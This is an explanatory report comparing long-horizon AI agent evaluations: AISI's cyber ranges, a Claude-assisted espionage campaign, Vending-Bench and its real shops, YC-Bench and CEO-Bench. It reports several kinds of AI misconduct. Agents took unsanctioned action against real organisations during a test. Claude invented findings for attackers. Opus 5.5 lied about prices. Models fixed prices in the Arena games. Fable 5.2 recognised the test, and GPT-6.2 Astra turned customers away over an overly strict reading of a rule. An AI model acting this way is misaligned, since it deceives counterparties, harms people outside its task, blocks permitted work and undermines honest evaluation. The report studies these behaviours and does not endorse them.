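AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant any route to the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

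*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. An agent that works unattended for nearly two days and succeeds in all eleven attempts evidently keeps to its aim, so if these models are weak in strategic coherence, this kind of campaign does not reveal it.

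The agents received only an objective. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Those ranges may not have required it, because an agent that finds a planted weakness can often use a known technique. Without a planted weakness, the agent has to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing, which brings Zero Energy closer to a real campaign.

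Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the agents extra access to internal systems, so they started further along than AISI intended, roughly as if an earlier intruder had already gained a foothold. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version. The test also ran with OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse switched off, and AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But AISI considers the result a lower bound, since a better harness or human guidance might improve it.

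### Did puzzle scores predict the attacks?

Among leading models, the puzzles and the corporate range gave similar rankings. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert puzzle scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview (slightly below AISI's earlier figure) and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that both averaged around 22 steps. GPT-5.4 did not complete it in any of ten attempts. The similar rankings are unsurprising, because a generally stronger model should do better on both.

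Two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse in the long attack on the corporate range than their puzzle scores suggested, as the separate-ability view would predict. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles at all four levels of difficulty, but on the range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

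GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If all its runs stopped at the same step, the most likely cause would be a missing technical skill, whereas a model that was losing track of its work would probably stop at different steps. AISI says the published trajectories don't show whether the cause was insufficient security skill or an inability to sustain planning. Multiplying success rates on AISI's puzzles wouldn't settle the question either, because the puzzles are not the stages of the range. Settling it would require testing each of the 32 steps separately, from its own checkpoint.

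*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which Irregular carried out with OpenAI, provides a more direct comparison. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on well-defined single tasks, open-ended objectives involving real software and devices, and multi-stage scenarios that require planning and recovery. Both models also attempted Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
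| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Open-ended objectives on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| AISI's Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 finished runs |

The single tasks ranked the models correctly but gave little idea of how far apart they would be on whole operations. Much of the gap on the scenarios could come from small differences compounding over several stages. If a scenario consisted of three network stages, three exploitation stages and one evasion stage, multiplying the single-task rates would predict success rates of 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the actual 27% and 59%. A mix of stages that fits is easy to find once the results are known, so the match is no evidence that the scenarios work this way. It does show that a separate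 planning ability isn't needed to explain the gap.

Another explanation is that the single tasks did not test an important component skill, discovering new weaknesses in well-protected systems. The open-ended objectives had no planted weakness or predefined path, and GPT-6 Astra achieved about two and a half times as many of them as GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had no planted route either. It may be that both models can keep to a long plan but only GPT-6 Astra can discover such weaknesses. METR's software tasks had a similar gap, since they did not measure research judgment. However, the open-ended objectives may themselves be long undertakings, so they do not clearly separate this skill from the ability to keep to a long plan.

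Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduced the multi-stage scenarios, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must sequence the tasks, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, although the failures it describes would more naturally lead such tests to overstate it.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built security tasks with checkpoints to find out which ability failed. They recorded whether each run reached the point where the agent could use the ability in question. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information, complete several other actions and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, but many of the failed runs had never found the information, so forgetting could not explain them. Once the model had found the information,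 it usually finished the task.

They then tested this explanation by intervening, which was not possible with AISI's trajectories alone. In a study planned around 92 versions of the task, some runs received a hint that addressed the suspected obstacle, and matched runs received a message of the same length with no useful content. The model found the information 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% without it. The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and for that model finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. A well-supported diagnosis for one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

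The harness complicates any ranking of models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests by Booz Allen, a US government contractor, in which 18 models attacked a working network. Claude Mythos was the only one to complete the attack, but an inexpensive harness later removed its lead. Ordinary software could apparently supply much of what the other models had lacked, so a model's scores in one harness may be a poor guide to what it will do in another.

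### Networks that nobody defends

The most serious limit of these tests is that nobody was trying to stop the agents. The two older ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI concluded in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and the December result doesn't show whether the Astra models could go undetected in such systems.

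Defenders would make persistence less useful. In the earlier example, an agent with a 5% chance of getting past an obstacle on each try will eventually succeed if its budget is large enough. But if each failed try has a 2% chance of alerting a security team that throws the agent out, its chance of getting past the obstacle first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 72%, even with unlimited tokens. For four such obstacles, the chance is 28%. The gains that AISI measured from larger budgets could therefore be much smaller on a defended network.

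Some evidence suggests that current agents would have this problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published in March 2026, that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on realistic networks and found that they left warning signals when defences were present, struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and varied a lot from run to run. Evasion was also the only individual skill in Irregular's tests that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This component score may give a useful warning that the simulated campaigns do not.

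RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. It reports that one model used progress that another model had made on the same system, which can make a simulated campaign easier by accident. Unless evaluators fully restore the network between runs, a later agent may begin partway through the campaign and get credit for all of it.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

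Real attackers don't need an agent that can carry out every part of an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, and decided what data to take.

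Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as a campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. AI did perform most of the actions, but the description is misleading about the planning, because choosing a target and deciding whether to continue are a large part of the strategy even though they involve few actions.

Human decision points can also make an unreliable agent much more useful. Suppose five decision points divide an operation into six parts, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each part. Alone, it would complete the whole operation less than 2% of the time. If a person checks each part and lets the agent try up to three times, its chance of completing each part rises to 87.5%, and its chance of completing the operation rises to 45%. The person has in effect turned one campaign into six smaller tasks, each with a verified starting point. Success in such an operation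 is therefore better evidence of skill at individual tasks than of planning.

The checks mattered because Claude made serious errors. Anthropic said Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to verify its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without these checks, an agent could have based the rest of its plan on login details that didn't work.

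Some outside researchers who spoke to Ars Technica doubted that the attackers had gained much over existing automated tools, and pointed to the small number of successful break-ins. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to check its report. The figure of 80% to 90% is the company's own estimate, and counting the work differently could give a very different share.

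In 2026, agents took over more of the planning in a few real incidents, some of which nobody intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in July in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, but it had not approved those targets. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions an intrusion that lasted several days and was spread over many agents. A campaign divided in this way need not be limited by how much context one agent can hold or how long it can run.

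There is less evidence about deliberate attacks. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country in mid-August, but does not say who chose the targets or approved the main decisions. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four developers reached real systems during security tests over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. As of late September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

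## Vending-Bench: a simple business run for a year

An agent that fails to break into a network may lack the expert skill the task requires. In February 2025, the testing company Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation designed to rule out that explanation. The agent runs a single vending machine. It orders stock, fills the machine, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a small daily fee, all of which are easy. The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson, reasoned that if the business still collapses after a few months, the agent must be failing to stay coherent.

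### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has twelve slots. It looks up products with a search engine and orders them from wholesalers by email. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, does the physical work of stocking the machine, changing prices and collecting cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also wait until the next morning.

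GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the wholesalers' replies from information about real companies. An equation calculates how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o set a reference price, the number of units that sell per day at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to the price. With an elasticity of −1.5, charging 20% more than the reference price cuts sales by 30%. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

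The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its purchase price.

### Misread deliveries

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907. The other seven averaged less than $600. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs but sold nothing in its worst.

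Most failures began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent told its helper to stock the goods. The helper reported an error because the delivery was due later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for another explanation. In one run, Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. After a similar mistake, o3-mini eventually stopped calling its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages describing the calls in ordinary sentences.

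These failures don't fit the original reasoning very well. Misreading a delivery date is a mistake in a single easy job, and an evaluator could test for it in minutes by giving an agent the email and an empty storeroom. Backlund and Petersson did not test the jobs separately, so they assumed that the agents could do each one. The failure to recover is better evidence of a coherence problem, since the agents had months left and most of their money. But an agent might also fail to recover in the short test.

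The human baseline was one person who had never seen the task, played for five hours and finished with $844. That was less than Sonnet's average but more than any model's worst run. Comparing worst runs favors the person, because each model had five runs and the person had one. But the person reached only day 67, and so had less time to earn than o3-mini, which lasted up to 222 days. One person's result also doesn't show how much people vary, though Backlund and Petersson expected little variation, partly because the person thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

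"Vending-Bench" also examines whether the agents failed because their context windows filled up. Across the nine models, the average day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the average day the window filled. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled. But with only nine data points, the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. A full window also does harm only once something the agent needs drops out of it, which may happen weeks later. The result counts against the idea that growing text alone causes the collapse, but memory loss could still contribute.

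### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which runs for a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent again starts with $500, but its score is now only its final account balance. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

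In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and undercut each other's prices, but each has its own score. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which every agent was buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

The newest scores come from 新智元's Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences mean little because each score is an average of five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives error margins of about $1,000 to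 $2,000 for most of the leading models.

Fable 5.2's position is surprising because it has the highest score on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis computes from a range of tests. The table combines the balances with index scores from *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) and *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026).

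| Model | Intelligence Index | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $9,628 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $16,484 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $15,515 |

The three models with nearly equal index scores differ by up to $7,000 on Vending-Bench 2. Something other than general capability evidently determines which of the strongest models earns the most, as the separate-ability view predicts, though it need not be coherence.

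### The $63,000 reference figure

People often compare these balances with $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that figure as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year, and concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of the estimate.

But the figure of $63,000 a year is an estimate, and nobody earned it by playing. Andon Labs designed the simulated economy, so it knows how demand responds to price. A human player would have to discover this by trying different prices and losing sales. The only person in the original study made $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day, while the estimate works out to about $173 a day. The two versions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap shows that the estimate has little basis in measured human play. The estimate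 is better treated as a rough indication of how much room for improvement remains.

### Coherence or cheaper soda?

Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is a sign of coherence, but getting good prices is largely a component skill.

The second factor can have a large effect. Suppose two agents each sell 40 items a day at $2.20, but one pays $1.00 per item and the other $1.40. After the daily fee, the first makes $46 a day, or $16,790 a year, and the second makes $30 a day, or $10,950 a year. Both agents are coherent, yet the gap is nearly as large as the one between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also placed orders too small for wholesale discounts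 and had trouble remembering things, so bargaining is probably only part of the explanation.

Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. In a 2026 talk, Petersson attributed the drop to Anthropic removing a part of its training that was meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the balance also depends on specific commercial training that may have little to do with keeping to a plan. Opus 4.8 may also have earned less because it behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as a step forward in alignment, with fewer price cartels than earlier models.

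An agent's earnings over the year would be more informative than its final balance alone. An agent that buys badly earns slowly from the start, while one that loses track of its work earns well for a time and then earns less. Losing a supplier or having a slow season could also slow earnings, so a good test would give every agent the same supplier and fixed purchase prices. Any remaining differences would come from pricing, stocking and persistence.

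Knowing about the test can also affect the score. Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a deliberate trap and suspected that the other parties in its deals were fake. Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks explains only part of the model's poor result. Knowing the rules should help with pricing, but constant suspicion could make an agent pass up good deals, so it is hard to say whether the score is too high or too low.

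### Suppliers that believe the agent

Another objection is that a language model playing a supplier may give discounts too easily. A real wholesaler has costs to cover and may ask to see a competitor's invoice, while a language model writes a plausible reply to each email, and giving in to a confident buyer is often plausible. An agent could then earn money with empty promises and invented offers that would not work on a real company.

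Andon Labs documents Opus 5.5 lying about the prices it had paid. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar lie about a competing quote.

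The simulation may also penalize agents too little for treating customers badly. Andon Labs lists price, season, weekday and weather among the factors that determine sales, but doesn't mention reputation. If refusing refunds has no effect on later sales, an agent that always refuses them will make more money than an honest one. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both often refused refunds.

Lying doesn't explain the ranking, however. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it earned about $6,000 more than Opus 5.5, which lied repeatedly. The objection therefore matters most when comparing models with similar balances or using simulated earnings to estimate real ones.

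The Arena provides a partial check on the solo results, because competing agents have their own balances to protect and are harder to fool than simulated suppliers. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol had also done best of the three alone, but Grok's solo lead of $1,300 over Opus 5.5 disappeared. The agents still bought from simulated suppliers, so the check covers only their pricing and their dealings with each other.

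### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also put agents in charge of real shops. In June 2025 Anthropic described the first phase of Project Vend, in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius lost money, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The two companies then upgraded the model and made other changes for a second phase.

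A later machine in the Wall Street Journal's offices did no better. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

The simulation would not have predicted these losses, because an equation determines most of what its customers do. They decide whether to buy a can at the posted price and can demand a refund, but they can't persuade the agent over a long conversation to give cans away. Vending-Bench therefore barely tests the component skill of resisting such pressure.

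Some abilities did carry over. Petersson says the real vending machines ran poorly at first and became workable about six months later, and that Andon Labs eventually found them too easy. The company then moved on to a store in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. The agents running the store and the café worked out that they needed human staff, advertised the jobs, interviewed people by phone and hired them. Nobody had scripted these steps, so the agents were setting at least some of their own subgoals.

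But the businesses have mostly lost money. In September, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers in the San Francisco store and nothing useful to buy. At the café, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 replaced it and was much harder to manipulate. But it also refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, and that trade might have been a good investment. The café seems to have done better under GPT-5.5, but the comparison is weak because Gemini managed it during the unusual weeks of publicity after it opened.

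GPT-5.5 also defended the café's opening hours by pointing out that there were no sales outside them, although the café had never opened at other times. This is poor reasoning about evidence, and a short question could test for it. The problem at the radio stations looks more like poor planning. The agents spent money almost as soon as they received it, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. This habit would hardly lower a Vending-Bench score, because buying more stock as soon as cash arrives is a reasonable way to run a vending machine.

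Experiments on a real business can't be repeated, so Andon Labs has begun to clone real businesses in simulation. Each clone starts from the agent's real history up to some moment, and different models continue from there. Andon Labs used this method after Gemini agreed to a radio broadcast of a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. The agents also seemed less likely to notice that they were in a simulation. This is a component test that starts from a long, real history, and the experiments on software repairs suggest that such a start is much more informative than a clean one.

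### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the agents also chose which businesses to run. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on November 30, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment service and web hosting.

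| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

All three agents would have done better by leaving their money in the bank. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away customers, including an actor who plays Santa, because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly.

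Fable 5.2 made $698 from energy-code reports for builders, funeral programmes and other products, but spent more than that on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. This is a poor result, though many successful businesses also lose money in their first three days. A test this short can show whether an agent can find a customer, but not whether it would have learned from the losses and changed its plan.

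### MerchantBench and YC-Bench

Other simulated businesses help show whether the early breakdowns were specific to vending machines. *MerchantBench* simulates an online shop for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records and 26 tools. The agent learns of supplier problems promptly, but refunds, bad reviews and penalties arrive long after the decisions that caused them. *MerchantBench* tested eight models in two harnesses, with 48 year-long runs in total. The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. This comparison is much firmer than the $63,000 estimate because it uses results from people who played the simulation.

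Agents in MerchantBench often failed gradually. They took fewer actions, checked a narrower range of things, ignored delayed feedback, or saved a wrong assumption in their notes and kept relying on it. Early models on Vending-Bench also used their tools less over time. A long run can therefore be misleading about an agent's abilities, because an agent can reach the end of the year by mostly waiting for the next day.

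*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench for giving feedback too quickly, because an agent that sets a bad price sees sales fall the next day. In the *YC-Bench* simulation, the agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts from six clients and assigns staff to the work. About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer good money, but after the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount and the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures, and it has to write down what it learns because it sees just its last 20 turns.

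He and colleagues ran twelve models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million at the end, GLM-5 $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 just over $1 million. Seven models ended with less money than they started with. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so again the ranking did not simply follow general capability.

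Taking notes was the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and eight of the others wrote fewer than one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. It wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, and still went bankrupt twice. On the seventh turn of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without checking any.

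He and colleagues see this as a gap between reasoning and action. But they had instructed the agents in the prompt to run several contracts at once whenever possible, so Sonnet was also following instructions when it broke its rule. Grok 4.20 is a clearer case. It noted that it was about to run out of money, then accepted a contract from a client whose work it had never completed on time.

From such cases, He and colleagues conclude that coherence is a chain of four steps: noticing something, recording it, finding it again and acting on it. Gemini 3 Flash rarely recorded anything, while Grok recorded the right things but didn't act on them. If they are right, "strategic coherence" covers several abilities, and an evaluator could test each in a much shorter task. They also found many failures of ordinary skill. In seven models, a substantial share of missed deadlines came from assigning the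 wrong staff or too few, although the agents had all the numbers they needed to work out the right assignments.

If running long campaigns is a single ability, models should rank similarly across these simulations. Opus 4.6 did well on both YC-Bench and Vending-Bench 2, but He and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.6 ranked below Gemini 3 Flash on YC-Bench and above it on Vending-Bench. This is only one reversal, based on three runs per model. Another simulation, CEO-BENCH by Chen and colleagues, has agents run a start-up for 500 days.

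### Profit as a measure of obtaining resources

Backlund and Petersson's second reason for choosing a business was that an agent would need to obtain money in many of the scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous. A bank balance directly measures how well an agent does this. The balance also has no fixed upper limit, so agents don't quickly reach the top of the scale as they do on many tests.

The balance leaves out the cost of running the agent, which an agent paying for its own computing would have to earn back to keep going. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These sums are small next to a profit of $15,000, but the fifteen real businesses together took in only $826, and their combined loss of $2,742 does not include computing.

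Profit depends on the opportunity as well as the agent. One vending machine can sell only so much, so Vending-Bench can't show whether an agent knows how to turn its first $10,000 into a larger business. The real test had the opposite problem, and cautious agents did better than those that tried harder. Ranking agents by average loss would have put Fable 5.2 behind an agent that never found a customer, even though the ability to find customers is more worrying.

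The evaluators also supplied things that an agent acting alone would have to get for itself, such as a bank account and a legal way to take payments. Some differences between the models appeared here. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Gemini lost the most money but needed the least help of the three.

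Finally, a balance doesn't show how the agent got the money. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 suggested or entered a price-fixing deal in every one of its six Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and always decided against it. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. For a risk assessor, an agent that earns $9,000 through such tactics may matter more than one that earns $15,000 honestly. Vending-Bench gives agents an ordinary business to run, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent could not get money by other means, such as theft, fraud or blackmail, which could bring in far more than a vending machine.

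## CEO-Bench: a start-up run for 500 days

CEO-Bench, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu of Princeton University released in June 2026, tests whether agents can manage a company that, like many, has to spend for months before finding out whether the spending was wise. A vending machine gives faster feedback, because the soda an agent buys this week sells next week. In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional business that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million in cash and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

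On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5's average balance grew fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700. Its cash was much less steady in its best run on CEO-Bench. It fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days, dropped sharply and recovered several more times, and ended at $12.6 million. An agent that treated every fall in cash as failure would have abandoned that strategy long before it paid off.

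### What a price rise does

The agent manages the company by writing and running Python scripts. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, developing the product, adding computing capacity, paying for customer support and negotiating with large customers. A database of 19 tables holds records such as payments, cancellations and support requests. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), the agent can use the tools any number of times in each simulated week before moving to the next.

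The simulation has 26 groups of customers, and each customer has a budget and an expected level of quality. The agent can't see these and has to infer them from purchases, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Competitors also improve their products, tastes drift and the economy goes through cycles. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* explains that the researchers used fixed rules instead of a language model as the referee so that agents could not profit from empty promises, as they might in Vending-Bench.

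Under these rules, customers expect more quality when they pay more. On each billing day, a customer compares the company's plans, picks the one that most exceeds their expectations, and cancels if none is good enough. Suppose NovaMind has 1,000 customers who pay $25 a month, and 5% of them leave each month. The agent then raises the price to $30, and the share leaving each month rises to 15%.

| Month after the rise | Revenue at $25 | Revenue at $30 | Total gain or loss from the rise |
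|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23,750 | $25,500 | +$1,750 |
| 2 | $22,563 | $21,675 | +$862 |
| 3 | $21,434 | $18,424 | −$2,148 |
| 4 | $20,363 | $15,660 | −$6,851 |

The price rise looks like a success after one month but has become a loss after three. By then it has also done damage that the table leaves out. Dissatisfied customers send more support requests and complain in public, the company's reputation falls, and fewer new customers arrive, even from related groups that never paid the higher price. If a competitor launched a better product in the second month, the agent has two possible explanations for the cancellations.

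An agent could separate the two by experiment. The tools allow discounts for individual customers, so it could keep half of them at the old price and compare how many leave from each half. An evaluator could test that comparison in minutes, because it is an ordinary component skill. It is harder to test that way whether the agent would think of the experiment before raising the price, because a question about the experiment would suggest it.

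### Best runs in June and July

Chen and colleagues published revised results in July for 16 models. Each model ran the company three times with the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events. For each model that finished above $1 million in the July results, the table shows its best run and its June result. It also shows the result of a fixed strategy that uses no language model.

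| | Best run, June | Best run, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.1 million | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Fixed strategy | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

In the June results, three models beat the fixed strategy, but in the July results none did. The third of those models, GPT-5.5, finished with $21.3 million in June and is not among the models that finished above $1 million in July. The most quotable finding about CEO-Bench, that a handful of rules outperforms every AI model, is therefore true only of the July results.

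The fixed strategy's score did not change. That strategy never researches the market, negotiates with large customers or posts on social media, so a revision to one of those parts of the simulation could have lowered the agents' scores without affecting its score. Chance may also have contributed, since each figure is the best of at most three runs.

Reporting the best run favours agents that gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, so if bankruptcy counts as zero, its average across the three runs is $3.8 million. An agent that goes bankrupt two times in three still has a 70% chance of surviving at least one run out of three, and its best run can then look as good as a reliable agent's.

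Survival alone doesn't mean much. In June, Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.2 all reached day 500 in every run, but none finished a run with more than $418,000. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs, which kept it in business, but it never made a profit.

CEO-Bench uses a single seed, so every agent faces the same market. This makes the comparison fairer, but an agent may do well only because its habits suit that market, and one seed can't show whether it would do well consistently. In the simulated start-up by He and colleagues, which was run with three seeds per model, only three of 12 models consistently finished above their starting capital.

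CEO-Bench results for the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, do not seem to have been published. These models would probably score higher, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned about 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2. But the two simulations don't always rank models in the same order. Opus 4.7 ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, although it never finished CEO-Bench with more than $1 million.

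### The fixed strategy had 24 attempts

The fixed strategy offers three plans, at $12, $25 and $55 a month, and aims at a single group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and support spending to the number of customers, but otherwise does the same thing for 500 days.

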